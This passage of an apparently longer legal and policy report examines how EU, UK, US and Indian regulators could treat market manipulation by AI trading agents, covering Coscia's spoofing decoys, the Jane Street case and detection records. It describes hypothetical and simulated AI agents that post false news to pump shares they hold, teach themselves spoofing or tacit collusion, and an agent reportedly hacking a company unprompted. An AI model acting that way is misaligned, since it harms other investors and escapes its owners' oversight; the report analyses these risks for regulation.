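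The FCA has repeatedly said that it will apply these existing rules to AI and won't write special ones, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) explains. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how well ten firms that trade with their own money follow RTS 6. It found that all ten had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market, and that most had a clear definition of a material change. It was less favourable about the controls that matter most for manipulation. Some firms tested mainly whether an algorithm worked, and considered misconduct more thoroughly only after it had started trading. At some, the compliance staff didn't understand the algorithms well enough to challenge them, and some had not invested enough in surveillance. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the regulator required formal assurances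 of improvement from two of the firms.

Its work on AI since then has concentrated on retail customers. The Mills Review, which the FCA set up to study the long-term effects of AI, excluded wholesale markets, according to Ropes & Gray's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services*. In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and bad practice, after Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked for practical guidance by the end of the year. The main topics were the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reports Rundle's complaint that the document "shines little light" on what the FCA expects. Clear expectations matter because the regime relies on managers taking reasonable steps, and a manager cannot easily tell which steps are reasonable for a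 program that keeps learning.

In November the FCA published a further statement on AI agents. Firms and their senior managers remain responsible for the agents they use (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). The regulator's main concern is agents that start to move money or make investment decisions "at speed and scale" (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026). Technology companies cannot avoid needing a licence just by calling themselves providers (Stan, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, 2026). The licence requirement could become the most important part of the statement for markets, because a company that needs a licence also has to name responsible managers.

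In June, the FCA's chief executive, Rathi (2026), said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that legislation "will never keep up" with the technology. He wants AI agents to act as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets. According to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*, his draft speech for October would have human specialists judge possible AI-driven manipulation.

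### Cryptocurrencies and the AI Act

The Market Abuse Regulation doesn't cover most cryptocurrencies, because they are not legally financial instruments. MiCA, the EU's law on crypto-assets, fills much of this gap. Its Article 91 copies most of Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation, including the clauses on false information and undisclosed positions, and its Article 92 requires firms that professionally handle trades to look for abuse and report it. But MiCA has no counterpart to RTS 6, the rules for firms that trade by algorithm, and the criminal directive doesn't cover these assets.

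MiCA's market-abuse rules apply only to tokens that a trading platform has admitted, or that someone has applied to have admitted. They probably don't cover a joke token that trades only in an automated pool with no operator, although such tokens are the easiest to manipulate. If an agent like Lobstar Wilde promoted a token traded on a European platform, the agent's owner might argue that anyone could look up the agent's holdings on the blockchain. That defence seems weak, because the position must be disclosed properly and at the same time as the opinion, and few people who read a post look up the wallet.

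Britain does not yet have an equivalent in force. In June 2026, the FCA announced plans to bring cryptoassets into its market abuse regime, according to Investment Week's *FCA set to raise market abuse penalties and bring crypto into remit* (2026). The new rules are due to start in October 2027.

The EU's AI Act adds little to the rules on market abuse. Its strictest duties for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" uses, which in finance include judging whether people can repay loans but not trading. ESMA notes that the list of high-risk uses is open to review every year, and that a trading system intended to deal directly with people may have to disclose that it is AI. The Act also bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. An AI agent that persuades followers to make ruinous purchases might fall under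 this ban, but the word "purposefully" again raises the question of intent.

### An agent that promotes its own shares

Suppose an investor in Amsterdam gives a language-model agent €20,000 and a social media account, and tells it to grow the money. The agent buys 10,000 shares in a small listed company at €2.00. It then posts that the company is undervalued, which is an opinion, and that the company has just won a contract with an airline, which is false. The price rises, and the agent sells all the shares at €2.30, making the investor €3,000. The investor did not ask for the posts or read them.

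The agent cannot be liable, because it is not a legal person. The investor is the obvious candidate, but if a firm had run the agent, or if it had traded through a broker in Britain, other people could also be responsible:

| Who | Rule | What the regulator would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| The investor, for the false contract | Article 12(1)(c) | The investor ought to have known that the claim was false |
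| The investor, for the opinion | Article 12(2)(d) | The agent hid the position, and the investor profited from the post's effect on the price |
| A trading firm that ran the agent | The same clauses, and MiFID II Article 17 | For Article 17, that the firm's controls were inadequate |
| A senior manager of a British firm | Senior managers regime | The firm broke a rule in the manager's area, and the manager did not take reasonable steps |
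| The broker | Article 16(2) | Its surveillance was inadequate, or it failed to report a reasonable suspicion |

The case over the false contract depends on whether the investor "ought to have known" that the claim was false. A regulator could argue that everyone knows language models invent facts, and that anyone who lets one publish unattended should check what it writes. The investor could reply that knowing a model sometimes makes mistakes is different from having reason to doubt this particular claim. The regulator's argument would be stronger against a professional firm than against a customer who had connected an app to a brokerage account and assumed it would only trade. An explicit instruction never to post about shares in the account would also help the investor.

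Article 12(2)(d) is a better fit. The agent took a position, praised the share without disclosing the position, and sold at a profit. It wouldn't matter whether the opinion was sincere or even correct. The investor's best defence is that the clause applies to people who "take advantage" of their access to the media, which suggests that they must at least know about the opinion. No well-known case settles this for an automated post. If the agent had written "I own this share" in each post, the clause would not apply, but the false contract would still be a problem.

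The regulator might try to avoid the question of knowledge by treating the posts as "other behaviour" that gives a misleading signal under Article 12(1)(a). A court might well reject that argument, because if Article 12(1)(a) covered false posts regardless of what the person knew, the words "knew, or ought to have known" in Article 12(1)(c) would have no purpose.

A criminal case would be much weaker, since the investor did not intend any of this. The case would be stronger if the investor read the posts, realized that the contract did not exist, and let the agent sell anyway. In Britain, an investor who knew that the agent tended to invent news and did not care might count as reckless.

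Article 17 avoids most of these difficulties for trading firms, because the regulator can ask what a firm did to stop its agent from manipulating the market instead of what anyone knew about the posts. Private investors have no such duty, but their brokers might. ESMA writes in its briefing that a firm executing orders from someone else's algorithm is itself trading by algorithm, and that if only one of the two parties is an investment firm, that firm must make sure the trading follows RTS 6. ESMA was not writing about customers with chatbots, but the same reasoning could apply to brokers that open their platforms to outside assistants, as Scalable Capital has done.

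In practice the broker would see only a purchase and a profitable sale. RTS 6 requires surveillance of orders and trades but not of social media, and the posts are the only suspicious part of the scheme. The model's developer neither traded nor posted, so none of the rules in the table applies to it unless it also offers a service that needs a licence.

### Opaque models and gaps in liability

The best-known criticism of the European rules comes from the legal scholars Alessio Azzutti and Wolf-Georg Ringe and the computer scientist Siegfried Stiehl. In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021), they argue that the law relies on ideas such as intent and causation, which suit people and the programs they write line by line. Deep reinforcement learning can produce a strategy that its developers cannot explain. If nobody can foresee that a program will place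 an order, or establish why it did, the threat of punishment may not make its owner more careful.

Much of European law already addresses the problem of intent, because Article 12(1)(a) depends on the signal an order gives and Article 17 depends on the firm's controls. Opacity is also less of an obstacle than it seems. A regulator can see from order records that a program's large bids keep disappearing just after it sells, without having to interpret its neural network. A firm can also run the program in a simulator and change one thing at a time to see what affects its trading. A firm that cannot explain its program at all would have trouble meeting ESMA's expectations, which could itself be a reason not to use it.

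These replies work better against professional firms than in general. The rules on false information and the criminal offences still depend on what a person knew or intended. Where liability doesn't depend on this, the size of the fine still may, because Article 31 of the Market Abuse Regulation requires regulators to consider the person's degree of responsibility. Opacity could therefore reduce the penalties for manipulation without making it legal. It could also discourage firms from examining their programs closely, because a firm that discovers what its program is doing can no longer plead ignorance. The duty to test is meant to counter this, but the FCA's review suggests that some firms do not test seriously for misconduct.

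People who bought the shares at €2.30 may also find it hard to recover their money. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. A new directive on defective products, which applies from 9 December 2026, covers software but provides compensation only for injury, damage to property and loss of data, not for losses on shares. The buyers would therefore have to rely on national law, which differs from country to country.

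Azzutti and colleagues' argument is strongest on tacit collusion. In Dou and colleagues' noisy market, each program placed genuine orders but traded too cautiously. One clause of Article 12 covers people "acting in collaboration" to dominate supply or demand, but these programs did not collaborate in any ordinary sense. A regulator could argue that they kept the price at an artificial level, but it would then have to work out what the price would have been under competition and explain why a trader should be punished for not buying more. Competition law is no easier to apply, because it requires an agreement or at least some practical cooperation between firms. A regulator that found two programs earning too much this way could ask their owners to retrain them, but it would probably struggle to fine anyone.

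## American law and the problem of proving intent

Unlike European authorities, American authorities usually have to prove that somebody meant to mislead the market or ignored an obvious danger of doing so. This is manageable when a person designs the scheme, but if a program learns it by itself, there may be nobody with the required state of mind.

### What the authorities must prove

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the rules for shares and bonds, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces those for futures and most other derivatives. Both bring civil cases, while the Department of Justice prosecutes crimes. The main prohibitions come from two laws of the 1930s, the Securities Exchange Act and the Commodity Exchange Act:

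| Prohibition | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | A series of trades that moves a security's price or makes trading look active | Purpose of inducing others to buy or sell |
| Securities Exchange Act, section 10(b), with SEC Rule 10b-5 | Deception or manipulation connected with buying or selling securities | Intent to deceive or, in the lower courts, recklessness |
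| Commodity Exchange Act, ban on spoofing | Bids and offers on futures exchanges | Intent to cancel before the order trades |
| Commodity Exchange Act, ban on price manipulation | Creating an artificial price | Usually a specific intent to create it |
| Commodity Exchange Act, section 6(c)(1), with CFTC Rule 180.1 | Deception or manipulation connected with futures or commodities | Intent or recklessness |

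To find recklessness, courts generally require an extreme departure from ordinary care, with a danger of misleading people that the trader knew about or could not have missed. In some civil cases, the SEC need prove only negligence, under parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act. But section 17(a) covers deception in offering or selling securities, so it fits a program that spoofs to sell at a higher price better than one that spoofs to buy at a lower price.

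Courts also disagree about whether genuine trades can be manipulative. Some have accepted that an ordinary purchase is manipulation if its purpose was to move the price, while others require some additional deception. Dou and colleagues' bubble-planning programs would be a hard case under either approach, because nobody had told them to attract trend-followers.

The securities lawyer Joe Hall writes in *Agentic AI and securities law* that manipulation law has always been "built around an actor whose intent is to mislead the market". The first criminal conviction under the spoofing ban shows how prosecutors prove that intent when a computer places the orders.

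### Coscia's decoys

Michael Coscia, a futures trader, commissioned two programs and ran them for about ten weeks in 2011. The appeal court's opinion, the Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), describes one round of trading in copper, with prices in hundredths of a cent per pound:

1. The program offered five contracts for sale at 32755, slightly above the market price.
2. It entered large orders to buy at 32740, then 32745, then 32750. Demand seemed to be rising, and the five contracts sold at 32755.
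3. It bid for five contracts at 32750 and offered 184 for sale, first at 32770 and then at 32765.
4. Supply now seemed plentiful. The program bought its five contracts at 32750 and cancelled the large orders.

All this took about two-thirds of a second. A standard copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so a difference of 0.05 cents a pound is worth $12.50 a contract, or $62.50 for the round. Coscia's programs repeated the process tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million. One firm on the other side of the trades lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, and the head of another put its losses in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

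Coscia argued that his large orders were real, since anyone could have traded with them, and that high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders. The prosecution therefore had to show that he already intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them.

Michael Coscia's trading records were strong evidence that he intended to cancel his large orders before they traded. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61 per cent of his small orders traded but only 0.08 per cent of his large ones. Fewer than 1 per cent of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65 per cent of other high-frequency traders' large orders.

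Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy", with large orders to "pump" the market. He programmed them to cancel the large orders after a set time, usually a matter of milliseconds, if any part of the large orders traded, or once the small order had traded completely. The jury convicted Coscia, the judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the appeals court upheld the verdict.

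According to the court, an honest trader cancels an order because of something that happens after placing it, whereas a spoofer never intends the order to trade. The distinction is a fine one, because Coscia's programs also cancelled orders in response to later events. But one of those events was the passage of time, so cancellation was almost certain from the start.

Park's evidence seems to have mattered a great deal. Law360's *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Gov't Crackdown* (2017) reports that one judge pointed to it at the hearing as critical to showing intent. The Hedge Fund Journal's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* warns that the decision may not allow prosecutors to prove spoofing with statistics alone. But the court said that juries can infer intent from circumstantial evidence, and it did not rule out a purely statistical case.

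### If nobody had asked for a decoy

Suppose Coscia had instead used a learning agent like the one in Byrd's spoofing experiment, told it only to make money, and it had learned the same routine. The exchange's records would look the same, but Park could testify only that Coscia had wanted a profitable program, and the code would contain no rule about when to cancel. When investigators asked the real Coscia why only his large orders had such rules, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." His answer was weak because he had commissioned the rules, but the owner of a self-taught program could truthfully give a similar one.

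An investigator would still have plenty of evidence to examine. Training records might show when the agent started cancelling its bids and how its profits changed. Test reports and emails might show that somebody noticed this behavior. The investigator could also run a copy of the agent in a simulator and check whether it cancels every large order that is about to trade. A language-model agent might have written down its plan to raise the price with bids and then cancel them, which would be much like Park's testimony.

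But most of this evidence would be about the program, and the spoofing ban applies to a "person" who bids or offers with the intent to cancel. A company is responsible for its employees' intentions, but American agency law does not treat software as a legal agent, so the company is not responsible for the program's intentions in the same way. The program's written plan would incriminate the owner only if the owner had asked for it, or had read it and let the program continue.

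Once the owner knows what the program is doing, ordinary law works again. It may also work against owners who deliberately avoid finding out, because courts treat a person as knowing a fact if they strongly suspect it and take steps to avoid confirming it. A customer who simply never opens the agent's log probably doesn't meet that test.

Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* quotes Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying there is "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". The article accepts this in general but doubts that existing criminal law, which emphasizes a guilty mind, is adequate for AI agents. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked an outside company without human instruction, Hall's *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* considered whether anything could substitute for intent if no person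 was behind a financial crime.

### Recklessness and poor supervision

The smallest change would be for the CFTC to rely more on recklessness. It has said that reckless trading isn't enough for spoofing, but it could already charge the same conduct as reckless deceit under Rule 180.1. The CFTC would argue that the firm had let an agent place and cancel orders, rewarded it only for profit, and never checked whether the agent misled other traders. Each published experiment in which an agent learns to spoof makes it harder for a professional firm to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the result.

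The objection to a recklessness standard is that recklessness is hard to establish. A firm that ran a few inadequate tests would probably escape liability, and so would a customer who had never heard of spoofing. A negligence standard would cover more people, but almost any test that a firm skipped looks essential after something has gone wrong. Firms might then avoid using programs that learn, even ones that would not have manipulated the market.

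Developers are even harder to hold liable. The jury deadlocked in the trial of Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had built software for Sarao, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2019. That software did what a customer had ordered, but OODA Loop's *Herding, Hacks, and Hidden Bias*, which summarizes two 2025 reports by the Congressional Research Service, states that trading bots in derivatives markets have discovered manipulative strategies without human direction. The known examples of this come from simulations. The summary also lists liability standards for developers among the possible reforms.

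Regulators can already punish registered firms for failing to supervise their staff and systems properly, without proving that anyone intended harm. Risk Management Magazine's *How Regulatory Enforcement Is Shaping AI Compliance on Wall Street* (2026) describes two such cases by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. Brex Treasury paid a $900,000 fine after approving hundreds of potentially fraudulent accounts. The article traces this failure to a machine-learning model used on customers unlike those it was trained on. Interactive Brokers updated its share-lending algorithm so that it relied on the return of shares that never arrived. The article concludes that FINRA will pursue the firm using a tool, not the tool's supplier.

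Neither case involved manipulation, and most supervision duties apply only to registered firms. A fund that trades its investors' money may have fewer of these duties, and a private customer has none.

### Making the deployer answer for the agent

The most direct proposal would have supplied the missing state of mind by law. In December 2023, U.S. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, introduced the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2023), or FAIRR Act. The bill would have treated anyone who "directly or indirectly" deployed an AI model as having whatever intent or negligence the securities laws required for anything the model did. People who had taken reasonable steps to prevent the conduct, such as enforcing written policies, would have been exempt. Another section would have allowed triple civil penalties for violations that used deepfakes.

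This would solve the problem in the imaginary version of the Coscia case if the program had traded shares. The real Coscia traded futures, which the securities laws don't cover. The owner could no longer win by arguing that nobody had intended the decoys, and would have a reason to test the agent beforehand.

Only intent separates spoofing from a market maker's ordinary cancellations. If the law presumes intent, the authorities have to prove only conduct that honest traders also engage in. They could still have to show that a bid was deceptive, but a bid that anyone can accept is deceptive only if the trader means to withdraw it. An honest firm would therefore depend on the exception for reasonable steps, and the wording suggests that the firm would have to prove it took them. The British regime for senior managers has a similar test but puts the burden of proof on the regulator.

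The bill was also vague about who deploys an agent. A customer who connects a chatbot to a brokerage account arguably does, but so might the broker that opened its platform to chatbots. Weeks of simulation would be a reasonable requirement for a trading firm but an absurd one for the customer. A clearer version might put the duty on whoever can limit what the agent does.

### Judging by the harm

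The legal scholars Gina-Gail Fletcher and Yesha Yadav have criticized the law's dependence on intent in markets where algorithms trade. One alternative is to judge a strategy by its effects. A court would examine whether the program distorted prices or reduced liquidity, regardless of whether the cause was a person's decision, a line of code or behavior the program had learned.

Harm may also be a better basis for penalties than the manipulator's profit. In Byrd's spoofing experiment, that profit was tiny compared with the victims' losses. However, other traders gained most of what the victims lost, so a court would have to decide whether to count the victims' losses or only the damage to the market as a whole.

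The main difficulty with a test based purely on harm is that honest trades can do more harm than dishonest ones. Such a test would punish the investment company whose honest but clumsy sale probably set off the 2010 flash crash. Coscia's individual rounds of spoofing, by contrast, were small enough to pass unless the court added up thousands of them. Investors who feared being punished for honest sales might sell more slowly or not at all, and prices would then take longer to reflect bad news. Algorithms also make harmless mistakes all the time, and strict liability for every distortion would make it expensive to offer liquidity.

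A narrower test avoids some of the difficulty of proving intent by describing a pattern of trading without mentioning intent. Since 2016, FINRA and several stock exchanges have had rules against a frequent pattern in which a trader enters several orders on one side of the book, supply or demand changes, the trader's order on the other side trades, and the trader then cancels the first group. A learning agent that behaved like Coscia's programs would fit this description. An honest market maker would sometimes fit it too, which is presumably why the rules require the pattern to be frequent. The test's weakness is that an agent can find a different pattern, as Byrd's may have done.

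### Why collusion without agreement escapes

None of these proposals deals well with programs that learn to stop competing. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The Supreme Court has said that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful. If two firms merely observe each other's prices and adjust their own, they have made no agreement that Section 1 could prohibit.

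In the 1990s, economists suspected Nasdaq market makers of tacit collusion. The market makers eventually settled with the Justice Department, which had recordings of traders pressing others to keep to the prevailing prices, in addition to evidence from the prices themselves. The Q-learning programs in Dou and colleagues' experiments did not communicate with one another. The law can also apply when competitors knowingly exchange confidential data through a common supplier, as the department alleged in 2024 when it sued RealPage, which makes rent-setting software. Programs that react only to public prices don't exchange confidential data.

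Manipulation law doesn't cover this conduct either, because a small genuine order doesn't deceive anyone. Congress could outlaw the outcome itself, but courts might then punish firms that each had good reasons to become cautious.

### Controls set in advance and two abandoned rules

Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, expects AI to shift manipulation law away from punishing individuals and towards rules that shape the market in advance, and the United States already has some rules of this kind.

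The most important of these rules is the SEC's market access rule of 2010. A broker that sends orders to an exchange, for itself or for customers, must have risk controls under its direct and exclusive control. These controls must limit the broker's financial exposure and block orders that break regulatory requirements, and the chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC's first case under the rule was against Knight Capital, whose faulty software sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes in August 2012 and cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, and the SEC did not have to show that the firm meant to disturb the market. But like the European checks on orders, these controls are better at stopping mistakes than spoofing.

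FINRA also requires firms to supervise trading for signs of manipulation. Since 2017, the people mainly responsible for designing a broker's trading algorithms have had to register and pass an examination, so there is a named person to question even if that person did not intend any manipulation.

In 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, which would have required more high-speed traders to register, test their algorithms and keep their source code available for inspection. Trading firms objected most to giving access to their code, which is their main trade secret. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted general principles for exchanges instead. A learning agent's code reveals little about what it has learned, but the testing and record-keeping requirements would have given investigators evidence to use in place of Park's testimony.

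The SEC's 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics would have made brokers and advisers remove or neutralize conflicts of interest when their technology put the firm's interests ahead of its customers'. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025. The proposal addressed how firms steer their own customers, so it wouldn't have stopped an AI agent from deceiving other traders.

### Memecoins

In February 2025, SEC staff stated that typical memecoins are not securities, because people buy them for entertainment and speculation and not as a share in a business. The statement has no legal force, and it doesn't exempt a security that someone labels a memecoin. But under the staff's view, section 9(a)(2) and Rule 10b-5 do not apply to tokens such as GOAT, and the FAIRR Act's liability clause would not have applied either.

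Fraud in these tokens can still be illegal. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 covers commodities as well as futures, and the agency used it in 2021 to accuse the software entrepreneur John McAfee of a pump-and-dump in cryptocurrencies. Prosecutors can also charge wire fraud, but that requires intent. If an agent learned to promote its own token, a Rule 180.1 case based on recklessness would probably be the best option against its owner. The CFTC doesn't routinely supervise people who trade tokens directly, so it would first have to hear about the case.

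### Who answers for Robinhood's agents?

On 23 June 2026, less than a month after Robinhood opened accounts to outside agents, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats sent the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, 13 questions. They asked what the SEC had approved, when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether a broker's duties change when the customer chooses the agent. Other questions covered manipulation, herding, and agents that act on rumours or planted instructions. The lawmakers urged the SEC to return to the issues in its abandoned 2023 proposal and requested answers by 31 July.

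Robinhood calls the agents third-party tools, and its disclosures say that customers assume all risk for the agents' trades, as Finder reports. A contract can settle whether Robinhood or its customer bears a loss, but it cannot cancel duties that regulators impose on brokers. The broker that sends an agent's order to an exchange must still apply the market-access controls. It is less clear which other firms count as brokers. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) calls the position unsettled for firms that license or integrate trading agents for retail customers, especially if they create the route by which the software places orders.

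Atkins had already said in the spring, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy", and he called it a mistake to think that AI needs an entirely new regulatory regime. That principle covers a bank that runs its own agent, but it doesn't settle who deployed an agent if Robinhood supplied the account, another company supplied the model, and the customer connected them.

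*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a post on a personal blog written with AI assistance, reports that no public reply had appeared by 13 August. None seems to have appeared since. The post notes that the signatories belong to the minority party and cannot compel an answer, and that agencies sometimes reply to members privately. It also found no rule on agentic trading in the SEC's plans for the year.

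On 6 August, Warner and Kennedy introduced a new version of their bill, the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026), in the U.S. Senate. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk's *FAIRR Act* page, the SEC would have 180 days to write rules on how brokers, exchanges and others govern AI, including testing, monitoring, human oversight and limits on use. A council of financial regulators would have to report on threats such as manipulation and autonomous agents. The tracker describes the liability section as clarifying that firms cannot use AI to break or avoid securities laws, which is much milder than presuming intent. Such rules would set requirements for firms before an agent trades, but they would cover a private customer's agent only through the broker.

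Other proposals would loosen the rules. In August 2026, 78 organizations opposed a Senate cryptocurrency bill partly because it would let financial firms seek broad waivers of federal law for AI test projects, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *Nearly 80 Civil Rights, Labor, Consumer, Tech Accountability Groups Oppose AI Sandbox* (2026). PLANADVISER reported that Tal Cohen, the president of Nasdaq, told senators that existing laws can address many concerns about AI. When Warner asked whether any public-private body was setting limits on AI in stock exchanges, Cohen said there was none and that the country needed one.

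Recent enforcement has not tested any of this. In June 2026 a hedge fund founder faced five years in prison for spoofing (Appel, *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison*, 2026). In September the SEC brought cases over supposed AI trading schemes, promoted partly through WhatsApp, in which hundreds of small investors lost more than $15 million (Claims Journal, *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says*, 2026). Those schemes used AI only as a claim to attract investors. No American authority is publicly known to have brought a case over a program that taught itself to manipulate a market.

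## What it would take to detect manipulation by learning agents

In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused the American trading firm Jane Street of manipulating an index of bank shares. It built its case almost entirely from trading records. As far as outsiders know, people designed the strategy, but a regulator trying to catch a learning agent would need the same kinds of records and would face similar arguments about what they prove.

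### The case against Jane Street

The Bank Nifty index tracks 12 Indian bank shares. Traders can bet on it with options. A call option gains value when the index rises, and a put option gains value when it falls. On the day an option expires, its payout depends on where the index closes. On 17 January 2024, the expiry day SEBI examined most closely, options trading was worth 353 times as much as trading in the 12 shares, according to the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while fewer than 5,000 traded all three of the largest shares. Anyone who can move the shares can therefore mislead a much larger group of people who watch only the index.

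SEBI alleges that Jane Street did this in two stages (amounts in rupees):

| | Morning | Afternoon | Result for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and futures | Bought 43.7 billion | Sold 53.7 billion | Lost 0.6 billion |
| Options on the index | Built a bet of 321 billion on a fall | Closed part of the bet and let the rest expire | Gained 7.3 billion |

The 321 billion figure is the value of shares that would gain or lose as much as the options when the index moves slightly. If the index fell by 1 per cent, the options would gain about 3.2 billion, while the shares and futures bought that morning would lose about 0.4 billion. According to SEBI, the morning purchases held the index up, which made it cheaper to bet on a fall, and the afternoon sales then pushed the index down.

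SEBI found this pattern on 15 days. It alleges that on six other days the firm traded heavily late in the day to move the closing level of an index. Three of those six days were in May 2025, after the exchange had warned the firm in February about its trading.

To see the pattern, SEBI had to join records that are normally separate. An Indian company in the group bought and sold bank shares within the day, which foreign investors may not do in India. Viewed alone, that company was losing money on the shares, while affiliates in Singapore and Hong Kong made most of the profit on index options. Investigators first linked the companies through the janestreet.com address they had given when opening their accounts. They then combined profits on shares, futures and options, picked out the 30 most profitable days for Bank Nifty options, and kept the 19 on which options expired. They examined those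 days minute by minute and analysed 17 of them in detail, along with one from an earlier review.

SEBI began looking into Jane Street's trading in April 2024, prompted by news reports rather than routine surveillance. The reports described a lawsuit in which Jane Street accused others of using its secret strategy for Indian options.

SEBI estimated that Jane Street had made unlawful gains of 48.4 billion rupees (then about $570 million) on the 21 days. It ordered the firm to hand over that sum and barred it from the market until it did. Fortune (2025) reported that the firm had made $4.3 billion from trading in India in a little over two years.

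### What the records prove

SEBI inferred the firm's intentions from its trades. The firm traded about five times as much in shares and futures as it had the day before. It reversed its morning purchases within hours, at a loss that SEBI considers predictable. SEBI concluded that the purchases made sense only as a way to influence the options.

Jane Street denies manipulation. It told its staff that the trades were "basic index arbitrage", Business Standard reported. An arbitrageur buys whichever of two linked assets is cheaper and sells the other, which would explain why the firm bought shares while using options to bet against the index. Arbitrage alone doesn't explain why the options position was more than seven times as large as the position in shares. But a firm can combine arbitrage with an ordinary bet that prices will fall, and a large bet is legal.

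The evidence about the firm's effect on prices is weaker. SEBI compared each trade with the one before it. If a share last traded at 990.00 and Jane Street then bought at 990.25, SEBI counted this as a push of 0.25. By this method, the firm's morning share purchases pushed the index up by 49,048 points and everyone else pushed it down by 49,194, when the index stood at about 47,000. The totals are so large because prices constantly bounce between the best bid and the best offer. When a buyer accepts the best offer, any rise from the previous trade counts as that buyer's push, even if the next sale reverses it. The figures are good evidence that Jane Street traded aggressively, but they don't show how far it moved the index.

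SEBI also chose most of the days by profit. It says that profits are not evidence of wrongdoing and that its findings rest on the trading patterns. But the index will usually have moved in the firm's favour on its most profitable days, whether or not the firm caused the movement. Comparing them with days when it traded the same way and lost money would be more informative. Jane Street's lawyer told the tribunal hearing its appeal that the bank shares had risen when the firm sold them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). That doesn't rule out an effect, because the shares might have risen further without the sales.

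Investigators have also disagreed with one another. Jane Street argues that two reviews in late 2024, one by the exchange and one by SEBI's surveillance department, found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). Both covered January 2023 to April 2024, a period that includes 12 of the 21 days in the order and the crucial day in January 2024. SEBI's review proposed that "the matter may not be pursued further", according to a Jane Street filing described by The Denver Gazette (2025). A new SEBI team then did a more detailed analysis and reached the opposite conclusion.

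In October 2026 SEBI said it was still investigating and had not issued formal charges, and that Jane Street had not replied to the July 2025 order, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026). The firm has deposited the money, which lifted the ban, but had not resumed trading in India as of early October. Its appeal is for access to evidence, specifically order logs that include prices, times and the traders on the other side. SEBI replies that it has already provided the information it relied on, and that the other traders' identities are irrelevant because it doesn't accuse them of collusion. The tribunal reserved its decision on 21 October, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026).

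According to the National Stock Exchange of India, SEBI has told exchanges to watch the firm for the patterns described in the order. SEBI has also looked for similar conduct elsewhere. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) reported that in September 2026 it acted against two related companies that it says used futures trades to distort prices and profit from options.

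A learning agent that could trade both shares and options might find such a strategy if it was rewarded for total profit, much as Shearer and Rauterberg's programs learned to lose money in one market to gain in another. To detect it, investigators could use order and trade records, links between posts and trading positions, tests of how programs respond to one another, and records kept inside trading firms.

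### Orders, accounts and algorithms

Detecting manipulation usually requires knowing which orders came from the same trader, and as Byrd points out, public market data doesn't show this. An outsider may see a large bid disappear just after a sale, but can't tell whether one trader was responsible for both. Exchanges and regulators can, because they have access to account records. With these records, they could detect spoofing like that of Michael Coscia, whose small orders were filled hundreds of times as often as his large ones. They could also detect a scheme like the one SEBI alleges, if someone combined the records from the different markets.

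The European Union goes further by requiring firms, when they report trades to regulators, to identify the algorithm that decided on the trade and the one that executed it. Investigators can therefore follow one program over time. Suppose a program cancels 60 per cent of its large bids in March and 99 per cent in June, and its sales increasingly happen just before the cancellations. An investigator could notice this change without knowing in advance what the program had learned. But an identifier is tied to a particular set of code or trading strategy, and a neural network can change its behaviour while its code stays the same. Regulators would therefore also need to know when the firm last retrained the program, or whether it learns continuously.

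Order records often cover only one market or country. The main American database of orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail, covers shares and share options but not futures. If an agent spoofed in S&P 500 futures to get a better price on shares, the spoofed orders would be recorded in a different system from the share trades. In Europe, each exchange keeps its own order records. A 2024 amendment to the Market Abuse Regulation provides for national regulators to share order data from exchanges with significant cross-border trading, which should make manipulation across several exchanges easier to find.

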